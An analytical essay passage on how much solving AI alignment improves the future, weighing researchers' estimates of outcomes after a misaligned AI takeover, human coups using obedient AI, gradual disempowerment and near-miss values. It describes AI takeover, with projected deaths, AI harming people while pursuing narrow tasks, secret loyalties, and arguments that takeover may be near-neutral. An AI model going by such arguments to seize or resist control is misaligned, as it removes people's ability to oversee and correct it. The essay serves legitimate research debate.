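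Christiano thought people confuse the question of whether a future run by AI would be good with the question of whether an AI deserves moral concern. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, yet want things that would make the universe worthless. People who think of AI as humanity's children tend to trust it to do something worthwhile. Christiano found it just as realistic to compare AI to a corporation, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading across the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. He also worried that developers would make AI systems good at attracting sympathy whether or not they deserved it.

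But he did think some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he defended this with a thought experiment he called "completely insane". Suppose a civilisation simulates a planet like Earth until intelligent life evolves there, then gives the simulated beings control of the real world. Nobody has aligned these beings with anyone, but they arose in much the same way as their makers. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes, and all of them would avoid a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new home without giving up their own, so each civilisation would first test whether its simulated beings would hand over control in the same position.

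Even if this argument works, it applies only to AIs that resemble an evolved species and have passed a test of character. An AI that came out of ordinary training and then overthrew its developers meets neither condition. Christiano nevertheless guessed that the value of unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building it, though he said that more thought could move this to 0% or above 90%. If such an AI's future would otherwise be worth nothing, U is a quarter of A. The 22% chance of takeover he later estimated would then reduce the future's expected value by 16.5%. He still strongly preferred aligned AI because it would leave people free to choose a successor later, when they understood the question better.

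### Barnett's argument that alignment is roughly neutral

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, argued in 2024 that U might be about as high as A under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it. Aligned AI would satisfy human preferences, and misaligned AI would satisfy its own. Since somebody's preferences get satisfied either way, Barnett concluded that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer one to the other. If he is right, the gain p(A − U) is close to zero however likely a takeover is. He still thought alignment matters a great deal to people alive today.

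His conclusion fails if misaligned AIs would feel nothing. Barnett thought they probably would be conscious, because developers would train aligned and misaligned systems on much the same human data and because consciousness doesn't seem to be rare. Octopuses and humans both appear to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This is some evidence that evolution readily produces consciousness. It bears less on Soares's view, because he expects evolved species to be conscious more often than AIs trained to be clever.

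Barnett's conclusion also fails if humans are more likely than AIs to fill the universe with good lives on purpose. He doubted this because few people are total utilitarians, and when humans create conscious creatures in large numbers, they usually do it for food. He expected people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption.

Greenblatt replied that nearly all of the value would come from whoever was deliberately trying to create it. Computers running the best lives anyone could design would hold far more value than the same computers doing economic work that happened to involve some feeling. If the people who wanted to create such lives held only 10% of the wealth, and everyone else competed for status through things like land on Earth, that minority could buy most of the computing power in other galaxies cheaply. He also expected people to reflect on their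 values for a very long time, and expected thoughtful humans to agree with him more than AIs would. By his standards, even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might get a hundredth as much value from the same computer as those humans would.

Barnett answered that it makes no difference to a utilitarian whether wellbeing comes from selfish or altruistic motives. An AI that makes itself extremely happy adds as much wellbeing as a philanthropist who makes someone else equally happy. Greenblatt thought purely selfish agents would add little because they would have no reason to multiply. Barnett applied the same reasoning to humans, arguing that a few billion rich people might have less total wellbeing than a vast population of poorer AIs.

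Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reduced the dispute to a small model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. If aligned AI gives every human set equal weight, his values get a weight of 1 in 1,000. If a misaligned AI instead draws S sets at random from the million, the chance that it draws his values is S in a million, and if it does, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore 1 in a million, which makes human control a thousand times better by his values.

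The factor of a thousand depends entirely on the assumption that the AI draws from the full million sets. If training on human writing confined it to the thousand sets that humans hold, the expected weight would be 1 in 1,000 and human control would have no advantage. Barnett's case depends on something close to this, which the selection effect puts in doubt. Barnett also asked whether Shah should worry as much about the next generation of humans, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah said he would worry about that to some extent, but he shares far more background with future humans than with a misaligned AI.

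### One ninth, or less than nothing

The researcher Eric Neyman asked Greenblatt whether, by Greenblatt's values, a misaligned AI's world would "round to zero". Greenblatt guessed that human control would achieve about two thirds of the value of a future he controlled himself, and that misaligned AI would achieve about one ninth. He called both figures "incredibly unconfident", and they leave out any gains from trade with distant civilisations.

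If the future he would choose is worth 1, then the future after a takeover (U) is worth 1/9, a sixth of the alternative (A), which is worth 2/3. The future he would choose may not be the best feasible one, since he might make mistakes too. He assigns zero to a universe in which nobody ever makes much use of other galaxies. If aliens would otherwise settle those galaxies, he thinks a misaligned AI would be somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth at all.

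The high figure for human control depends on what people would do with a vast surplus. Greenblatt expected more than half of the computing resources beyond our galaxy to go to projects that came out of careful, altruistic reflection. He argued that rich people already give away a fair share of their wealth and spend much of the rest on status goods, which don't require resources on that scale. People who never reflect probably wouldn't want those resources.

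Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI since the 1990s, disagreed that U is positive. His best guess was that a universe under misaligned AI has negative expected value, though he was very uncertain. He gave some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering, and thought the worst possible use of a computer might be much worse than the best use is good. Greenblatt allowed that it might be five times as bad. If so, an AI that devoted 1/45 (2.2%) of its resources to the worst possible experiences would cancel out a U of 1/9. But Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect an AI to aim at anything so terrible, and thought accidental suffering would be far less intense.

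An AI that was indifferent to suffering might create it by accident. Pain seems to have evolved because it controls behaviour well, so the AI might build huge numbers of worker systems that feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to make them work. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that efficient minds will not run on pain and pleasure. If that is right, both the suffering and most of the unplanned happiness disappear. People who reject the prediction of an empty universe because they think machines can easily be conscious should therefore be less sure that U is positive.

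### How many people would die

Greenblatt's one ninth is about what happens to the galaxies. He estimated deaths on Earth separately in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

Most of the danger comes from industrial growth, because an AI that expanded its factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. Sparing humans would probably delay it by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare them, either because it cared a little or because someone else would reward it. He gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive both exists and is enough. After adjusting for AIs that care more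 than slightly or don't want to expand so quickly, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial growth. The possibility that an AI actively wants to kill people or transform them against their will adds about 4 percentage points. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he gives the struggle for power a 5% chance of doing so, and expects it to kill about a quarter of people on average.

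One commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't fill a hundredth of the basket with apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued humans would still prefer another galaxy to human survival. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that people have such motives, since hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter doubted that a trained AI would share this trait. If he is right, the 25% would rise considerably.

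None of this changes U very much. If an AI uses a billionth of its resources to spare humanity, eight billion people live, but the future of all the other galaxies stays the same. Greenblatt says that even without extinction, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much less good. On Barnett's view, it is also possible that everyone dies and the long-run future is as good as it would have been under human control.

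### From U to the value of a solution

The table shows p(A − U) with the chance of takeover at 20%. One column uses Greenblatt's two thirds for A, and the other uses MacAskill's illustrative 0.1.

| U | Gain if A = 2/3 | Gain if A = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.111 | −0.002 |
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.020 |
| −1/9 | 0.156 | 0.042 |
| −2/3 | 0.267 | 0.153 |

When A is 2/3, lowering U from one ninth to zero raises the gain by only a fifth. To double the gain, U would have to fall to −4/9, meaning a takeover would be far worse than an empty universe. Estimates of p differ by much more than that, so for someone with Greenblatt's view of humanity, the exact value of U matters less than p unless Barnett or a strong version of Dai's view is correct.

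U matters much more when A is 0.1. Lowering U from zero to −1/9 doubles the gain, and raising it to one ninth makes solving alignment slightly harmful, because the AI would then use the future better than humans would. But few people who think A is 0.1 would also think U is one ninth. If humans achieve so little because only a narrow range of futures is good, a misaligned AI will probably miss that range too. Keeping Greenblatt's ratio of one sixth instead gives a U of about 0.017, and the gain is again about 0.017.

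## How good would the future be if alignment were solved?

If people solve alignment, they keep the power to decide what happens next, and how good the future is depends on how they use it. Greenblatt's figure for human control was two thirds, while MacAskill's is a tenth or less. Neither thinks aligned AI would make people good, but they disagree about how many people would try to find out what is best and how closely those people would agree.

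### The case for a high A

*Why might the future be good?* (2013) describes two stories Christiano often heard. In one, people want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to create a valuable world. Greenblatt relies on the second story. He told Barnett that an altruistic minority could cheaply buy most of the distant computing power while everyone else competed for things like land on Earth. Aligned AI would help that minority use it well, because people could get advice from systems much smarter than they are, and some would use that advice to work out what is worth doing.

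Greenblatt concedes that fashion could make computing power a status symbol too. He thinks this is unlikely unless people reflect a great deal, in which case he expects them to become more altruistic as well.

An AI could be aligned in the narrow sense of trying to do what its user wants, and still flatter them instead of giving good advice. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, one participant worried that the first human-level AI systems might flatter people or do whatever they seem to want, rather than give competent and critical moral advice. Replying to a similar worry, Moorhouse said that developers find it easier to train a skill when they have plenty of agreed right answers, which moral reasoning lacks.

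### Value as a product of factors

The case for a low A has two steps. First, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible future. Second, they ask whether people would reach that range anyway.

They start from a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, with nature restored and hardly any suffering. They think even this world might miss most of the value that was possible. It might contain far too few people. Its inhabitants might have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well, ban the most valuable experiences, or treat digital beings (minds that run on computers) as property.

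Often no choice is safe. If digital beings have no rights, they may live much worse lives than they could have. If they have full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that serious moral errors are normal. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparable, and often nobody thought these practices were obviously wrong.

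One flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future if the value of the future depends on several factors multiplied together. Suppose five things matter, each scored from 0 to 1: how people treat digital beings, how many people there are, how well they understand wellbeing, how varied their lives are, and how they use space. A future that scores 0.8 on everything is worth 0.33. A future with four perfect scores and 0.1 for its treatment of digital beings is worth 0.1, although its average score is higher.

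Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what happens if each score is random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score is 0.5, so the expected product of five independent scores is 0.5 to the power 5, or about 0.03. To turn this into a value for A, we divide it by the value of the best feasible future. They put that value at about 0.48, using the 99.9th percentile. Their definition specifies the 99.99th percentile, which gives 0.64, and the table uses that figure.

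| Number of factors | Expected product | Best feasible future | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With five factors, the model gives a value close to MacAskill's own estimate, but nobody knows how to count the factors. A critical forum post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. Its author takes this to mean that improving the future could matter astronomically more than surviving. The result is also a reason to distrust the model, since anyone can lower the estimate by dividing one factor into several.

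The assumption of independence also matters, because a wise society would probably do well on many factors at once. If all five scores were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and A would be about 0.17.

The same post objects that the scores never fall below zero, even though people could easily create a future worse than extinction. In the 2026 thread, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think them very unlikely. Including them would lower A further.

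### Moral views that make the target narrow

The product model is only an illustration, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider different types of moral view. They call a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources, used equally well, create twice the value. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If nobody else would use the other galaxies for anything very good, then on such a view a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Settling every reachable galaxy wouldn't be enough to achieve most of that value, because some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and nearly all others may produce far less.

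As evidence for such large differences, they cite a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, but such minds could presumably have a much wider range of experiences than humans.

Someone who finds linear views too extreme might hold that value has an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia could be close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are also fussy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so in practice the view is still linear.

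The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it counts them separately, with the same limit for each, and a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half the limit for goods. By symmetry, one star system's worth of misery reaches half the limit for bads. A civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars would then lose half the possible value if even one star's worth of its resources went to something terrible.

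A view that subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, is no better than extinction, but adding one small utopia around a single star would make the whole future close to the best possible.

Someone unsure which view is right could average them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a person has equal confidence in three views. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 under the two views with upper limits and 0.0001 under the third, which is linear. The average is 0.53, so this person would put A above a half if they expected a common-sense utopia.

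Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about things of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other methods more plausible, and these give linear views more influence, but they call comparisons between moral views "very thorny". The low estimate of A therefore depends partly on how to combine moral views, which is unsettled.

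### Would people aim at the right thing?

A narrow target does not by itself make A low. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would aim for the best future as engineers aim for flight. They disagree with a surprising number of early readers, who thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was valuable and bringing it about.

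Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find today's moral agreement very reassuring, because people with different values agree about health, wealth and freedom when these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences both want to cure malaria. But if they could design new kinds of minds, they would design very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

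Past moral progress is not very reassuring either. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and designers could make digital beings that never complain, however bad their lives are.

The two authors also argue that agreement is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may avoid learning them, or find them so alien that they don't want to act on them. If there aren't, it is hard to see why people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways would reach exactly the same conclusions. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

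Wealth might make people more altruistic. A person's tenth house adds less to their comfort than the first, but saving a tenth life does as much good as saving the first. People who are rich enough might therefore spend nearly everything on others, even if they care only slightly about other people. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want a thousand more years of bliss, then another thousand, or want to keep acquiring galaxies.

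They also point out that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of those earnings. Greenblatt is more encouraged by what the rich give away. Annual giving may understate the total because it leaves out money they have pledged or will leave in their wills. But even a high estimate of their giving is weak evidence that they would support the right causes.

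### What trade could rescue, and when it fails

Groups that never agree on values can still trade. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that they may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a world where most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority of total utilitarians wants to fill the rest of the universe with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

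Groups can also sometimes get what they want from the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings who have both. Advanced AI would help by finding and enforcing such bargains. MacAskill thinks that trade, combined with partial moral agreement, is the most likely route to a near-best future.

But trade does little for groups that all want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Two religious groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other, even if they look similar to outsiders. If ten such groups have equal power, each gets about a tenth of what it wants. Early bargains might do better, because people who are not yet rich would give up distant galaxies for things they can use now.

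Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If those people comply, they have less to use for what they value. If they refuse and the threat is carried out, the result may be terrible. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill personally estimates that suffering should count four to ten times as much as happiness. If it counts ten times as much and takes the same resources to produce, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the value of using 10% of them well, reducing a future otherwise worth 0.1 to zero.

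Trade also helps only if someone with power holds the right values, which is less likely if only a few people have power. Even in a democracy, the majority might ban whatever a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to laws against psychedelic drugs, which on a hedonist's view arguably prohibit some of the best experiences money can buy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that trade would probably lead to a mostly great future on every type of view they consider except linear ones, provided people can prevent threats. If people can't prevent threats, trade would probably lead to such a future only on views that put an upper limit on value after subtracting bads from goods, and that don't count bads very heavily.

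### Why the estimates differ

MacAskill previously put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1%. He raised this to nearly 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely. He says this estimate excludes the risk of astronomical suffering. It also assumes that people avoid every near-term catastrophe, whereas A assumes only that they avoid a misaligned takeover. If other catastrophes have a 5% chance, his range for A would be about 4.8–9.5%.

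Part of the gap between this and Greenblatt's two thirds exists because he uses a different scale, measuring against a future that he controls himself. The rest comes from different assumptions about people.

Both sides accept that a small group could end up with a large share of the distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists would then be a tenth of that group. If one in ten is, as in Greenblatt's example, they would be the whole group and face no rivals for distant galaxies.

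The larger disagreement is about whether altruists would want the same things. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge substantially on his own, broadly utilitarian, views. He also cares less about any of his preferences that turn out to be accidental and that other thoughtful people don't share, which makes convergence easier. But A would be low if groups of humans disagreed as much as he expects to disagree with an AI, so that each group valued what the others built only a hundredth as much as what it built itself. If ten such groups each controlled a tenth of the future, it would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, to each of them.

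Greenblatt treats AI differently from humans because he expects current training methods to give AI systems messy and oddly specific values, and he knows of no similar argument about humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens, because what humans have in common is too vague to lead them to such a narrow set of conclusions. They think it more likely that hardly anyone converges, or that many kinds of minds reach the same conclusions because of something about the world. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be stronger.

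Both of those possibilities make alignment less valuable in the long run. If hardly anyone converges, A is small. If many AIs converge with humans, U may be nearly as high as A. The gain p(A − U) is largest if humans converge with one another but AIs don't converge with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this possibility less plausible, while Greenblatt relies on it.

In the 2026 thread, Moorhouse listed several views on which a great future is still likely. One view trusts that whatever process guides the future will discover what is valuable. Another asks only that one's own neighbourhood goes well and that the rest of the universe contains nothing repugnant. He thinks these views are weaker than they look but "not totally doomed". He also warned that low numbers can create the wrong mood, because a world given a low number can still be wonderful.

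### What a low A changes

If A is lower, the absolute gain from solving alignment is smaller, but the percentage improvement stays the same as long as U is a fixed fraction of A. For example, with a 20% chance of takeover and U at one sixth of A (Greenblatt's ratio), solving alignment makes the future 20% better whether A is two thirds or 0.07, although the absolute gain is almost ten times as large when A is two thirds.

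The percentage is enough to compare alignment with preventing an engineered pandemic that would cause extinction, because a low A reduces the value of both in the same proportion. Comparing alignment with helping people alive today requires the absolute gain, because the benefits of that help don't depend on A. When A is low, work to raise it could also add more value.

One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that a near-best future is a narrow target but doubted that people should aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared reaching such a future to sailing to a small island. The participant replied that since the ship will probably miss the island, it would be better to improve institutions and moral reasoning so that the world keeps getting better.

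MacAskill makes a similar proposal in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future even if they don't yet know what that future looks like. It might include a low risk of catastrophe, the ability to coordinate, and decision-making guided by good arguments. He defines it as a state with an expected value of at least 0.5.

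### The options a solution keeps open

If people keep control, they can still improve their values and institutions later, or hand power to AI systems they have chosen carefully, which they probably couldn't do after a misaligned takeover. Greenblatt cites this as a reason to think that keeping humans in control does more good than trying to improve the preferences of AI systems that might seize power. On this view, most other ways of making the future better depend on solving alignment first.

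A already includes the value of these options, so adding it separately would count it twice. But someone who estimates A by imagining today's values and institutions continuing forever has left it out. If their estimate is 0.1, and there is a 25% chance that people later raise the value of the future to 0.5, the correct figure is 0.2. With a 20% chance of takeover and U at zero, this correction doubles the gain from solving alignment from 0.02 to 0.04.

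MacAskill's estimate implies that people will probably not use their options well. If A is between 0.05 and 0.1 and no outcome is worse than extinction, the chance of reaching a viatopia can't be more than 10–20%. An option has value only if the people who hold it want to use it, and many of the reasons for a low A are also reasons to think they won't. For example, people with perfectly obedient AI might never ask it whether their values are mistaken.

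Some early decisions may also be impossible to reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that AI could speed up industry so much that people start settling other star systems within years or decades. The first settlers would claim nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach. If they divided those resources badly, later generations might know how to use them better but have no way to get them back.

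## Could solving alignment make the future worse?

The formula p(A − U) assumes that solving alignment prevents misaligned takeovers and changes nothing else. But solving alignment would also give people powerful AI systems that try to do whatever their operators want, and some operators might use them to make irreversible decisions for everyone else.

### Takeover by a few people

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Obedient AI systems could do those people's jobs. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes three dangers that Tom Davidson and two colleagues identified. AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders rather than to institutions. They could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI systems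 that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Power might also become concentrated without a coup. MacAskill points out that whoever builds superintelligence must decide whom it obeys. If AI soon did nearly all the work in the economy, the project that made this decision could turn into something like a world government.

Davidson tentatively thinks that this kind of human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. He makes the case in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

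Average people don't seize power, though, and an average AI might not either. Like Greenblatt, Davidson treats a takeover as evidence of bad values, but not proof. He considers it stronger evidence against an AI than against a person, because he is less certain what AI systems will value. People who seize power are probably more narcissistic, manipulative and callous than average, and they may be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But a completely secure ruler would have less reason to hurt people than past dictators had.

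Davidson's argument depends on AI systems staying as well-behaved as the chatbots of early 2025. He warns that developers will increasingly train AI on automatically scored tasks, which reward getting things done rather than being kind. The security incidents of 2026, in which Anthropic's models did harm while pursuing narrow tasks, fit that warning. He thinks an AI trained this way might waste much of the future but would still create a lot of value by human standards.

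Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further doubts when discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that AI systems often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, and that these goals might make no sense to humans. That reader also thought extinction was much more likely under an AI takeover, since almost no competent human wants everyone dead. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a ruler who could replace everyone with machines would behave.

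A third reader noted that extra alignment work makes a difference only in worlds where alignment would otherwise narrowly fail. A nearly aligned AI is more likely to keep some human values, so U may be higher in those worlds than on average.

### Human takeover in the formula

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2, U is 0.1, a future in which many people share power is worth 0.5, and a future after a human takeover is worth H. Suppose also that if alignment isn't solved, a human takeover happens in 10% of the worlds that avoid a takeover by misaligned AI.

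Solving alignment would then prevent a misaligned AI takeover in the 20% of worlds that would otherwise have had one. But a human takeover would happen instead in 40% of these worlds, because whoever commanded an AI capable of taking over could often use it to seize power themselves. In the other 80% of worlds, the chance of a human takeover would rise from 10% to 15%, because would-be dictators could rely on AI to obey them.

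If H is 0, the rescued worlds are worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average, up from 0.1. This adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the future's expected value. In the other worlds, additional human takeovers subtract 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the net gain is 0.02. The basic formula would give a gain of 0.07 because it keeps A at 0.45, its value before the solution.

| Value after a human takeover (H) | Gain in rescued worlds | Loss in other worlds | Net gain |
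|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| −0.3 | 0.016 | 0.032 | −0.016 |

Solving alignment could therefore be good even if Davidson is right that human takeover is worse than AI takeover. With these numbers, a solution is harmful only if H is below about −0.17, which means a human takeover would be considerably worse than extinction. If H is 0, a solution is harmful only if it more than doubles the chance of a human takeover in the worlds that would have avoided AI takeover without it.

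This increase is avoidable, because an aligned AI could work for an institution with rules rather than for one leader. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and limiting access to the systems, even for senior executives. Better alignment techniques would make AI systems refuse more reliably, but could also be used to make an AI obey a dictator more reliably.

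### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures work fairly well for people partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxes AI profits rather than wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

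Competition would speed this up, since a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. In the milder version, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly builds computing infrastructure for purposes irrelevant to humans. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

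All this could happen even if every AI system did what its user wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems are "not sufficient", but not that they do harm. A already includes this risk, since it covers every future without a misaligned takeover. If the future would otherwise be worth 0.5, and gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance of reducing that to zero, A is 0.4. With p at 0.2 and U at 0.1, this lowers the gain from solving alignment from 0.08 to 0.06.

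Solving alignment would be harmful only if it made disempowerment much more likely. It might raise the risk somewhat, because people delegate more to systems they trust. But if every AI system is trying to do what some person wants, it is hard to see why the economy would fill up with activity that nobody wants. Competition can produce such activity, as arms races show, but people with excellent AI advisers should be better at agreeing to stop. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But if the owners kept control of these companies, the result would be closer to rule by a small group than to the disempowerment of all of humanity.

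### Near misses

An AI with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one with completely unrelated values. Brian Tomasik calls such cases "near misses" on his website Reducing Suffering. An AI that nearly shares human values might create vast numbers of minds and get something important wrong, while an AI that pursues only paperclips has no reason to create minds.

Tomasik gives two examples. In the first, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it create as much as possible of what people hate. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures suffer from something like severe mental illness.

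A nearly correct message can do harm that gibberish would not. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff was asked about a suspicious email and replied that it was "legitimate", having meant to type "illegitimate". As a result, hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. Near misses hardly ever happen if there is no alignment research, because nobody is aiming AI at human values, and they don't happen if the research is perfect. More research therefore increases the risk up to some point and then reduces it, but nobody knows where that point is.

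A small chance of a near miss could outweigh the benefit of reducing takeover risk. Suppose research lowers the chance of takeover from 20% to 15%, A is 0.5, and a takeover by an AI with unrelated values leads to a future worth 0. The research then raises the expected value of the future by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Suppose it also causes one in 30 of the remaining takeovers to involve an AI with reversed values, and that such a future is worth −5. Greenblatt allowed that the worst use of a computer might be five times as bad as the best use is good. This lowers the expected value by 0.15 × 1/30 × 5 = 0.025, which cancels the benefit.

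The chance of reversed values is probably far below one in 30. Tomasik calls this a toy example and notes that developers could catch such errors by having independent teams specify the AI's goals. The miserable minds in his second example are more realistic, but he expects them to suffer much less for the same resources, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

He also doubts that an AI with values unrelated to human ones is safer overall, though he has no firm opinion about which is worse. A paperclip-maximising AI would simulate minds in agony if that were useful, while a near-miss AI might at least refuse to allow torture. He thinks people worried about near misses could do more by researching how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding some of the worst outcomes is easier than achieving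 one very specific good outcome, which is a reason to think this is feasible.

Aligned AI could also prevent suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that superintelligence could help prevent suffering on an astronomical scale as well as cause it.

### Animals, digital minds and the AI systems themselves

AI could do exactly what people want and still cause terrible harm to beings that people care little about. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with "our current, flawed societal values" might make today's moral blind spots permanent. Factory farming is one example, since AI that did what farmers wanted would make it cheaper and more efficient.

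The treatment of digital minds could matter even more. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could reproduce much faster than humans and live in many more environments. He thinks people may soon decide what rights digital beings have, and that AI-enforced laws could preserve those decisions indefinitely. Companies that profit from owning AI systems also have a reason to train them not to ask for rights.

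Whether this makes alignment harmful depends on what would happen without it. A misaligned AI has no particular reason to treat animals or digital minds well either. But if a future under human control contained enough suffering to be worse than extinction, A would be negative, and solving alignment would do harm unless U were even lower.

One reply is that people should build AI systems that can improve on present values. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. MacAskill also sees advantages in this, because a good method of moral reasoning can correct its own mistakes, while an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. But he doubts that companies will build such systems, because they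 want AI to be predictable and uncontroversial, and an AI that revises its own values may be harder to control.

Alignment research might also wrong the AI systems that researchers work on. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with Emma, a fictional computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers repeatedly trick her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, to see whether she will copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. Similar techniques are standard in AI safety. If an AI system has interests that matter morally, such treatment could involve deception, suffering and wrongful destruction.

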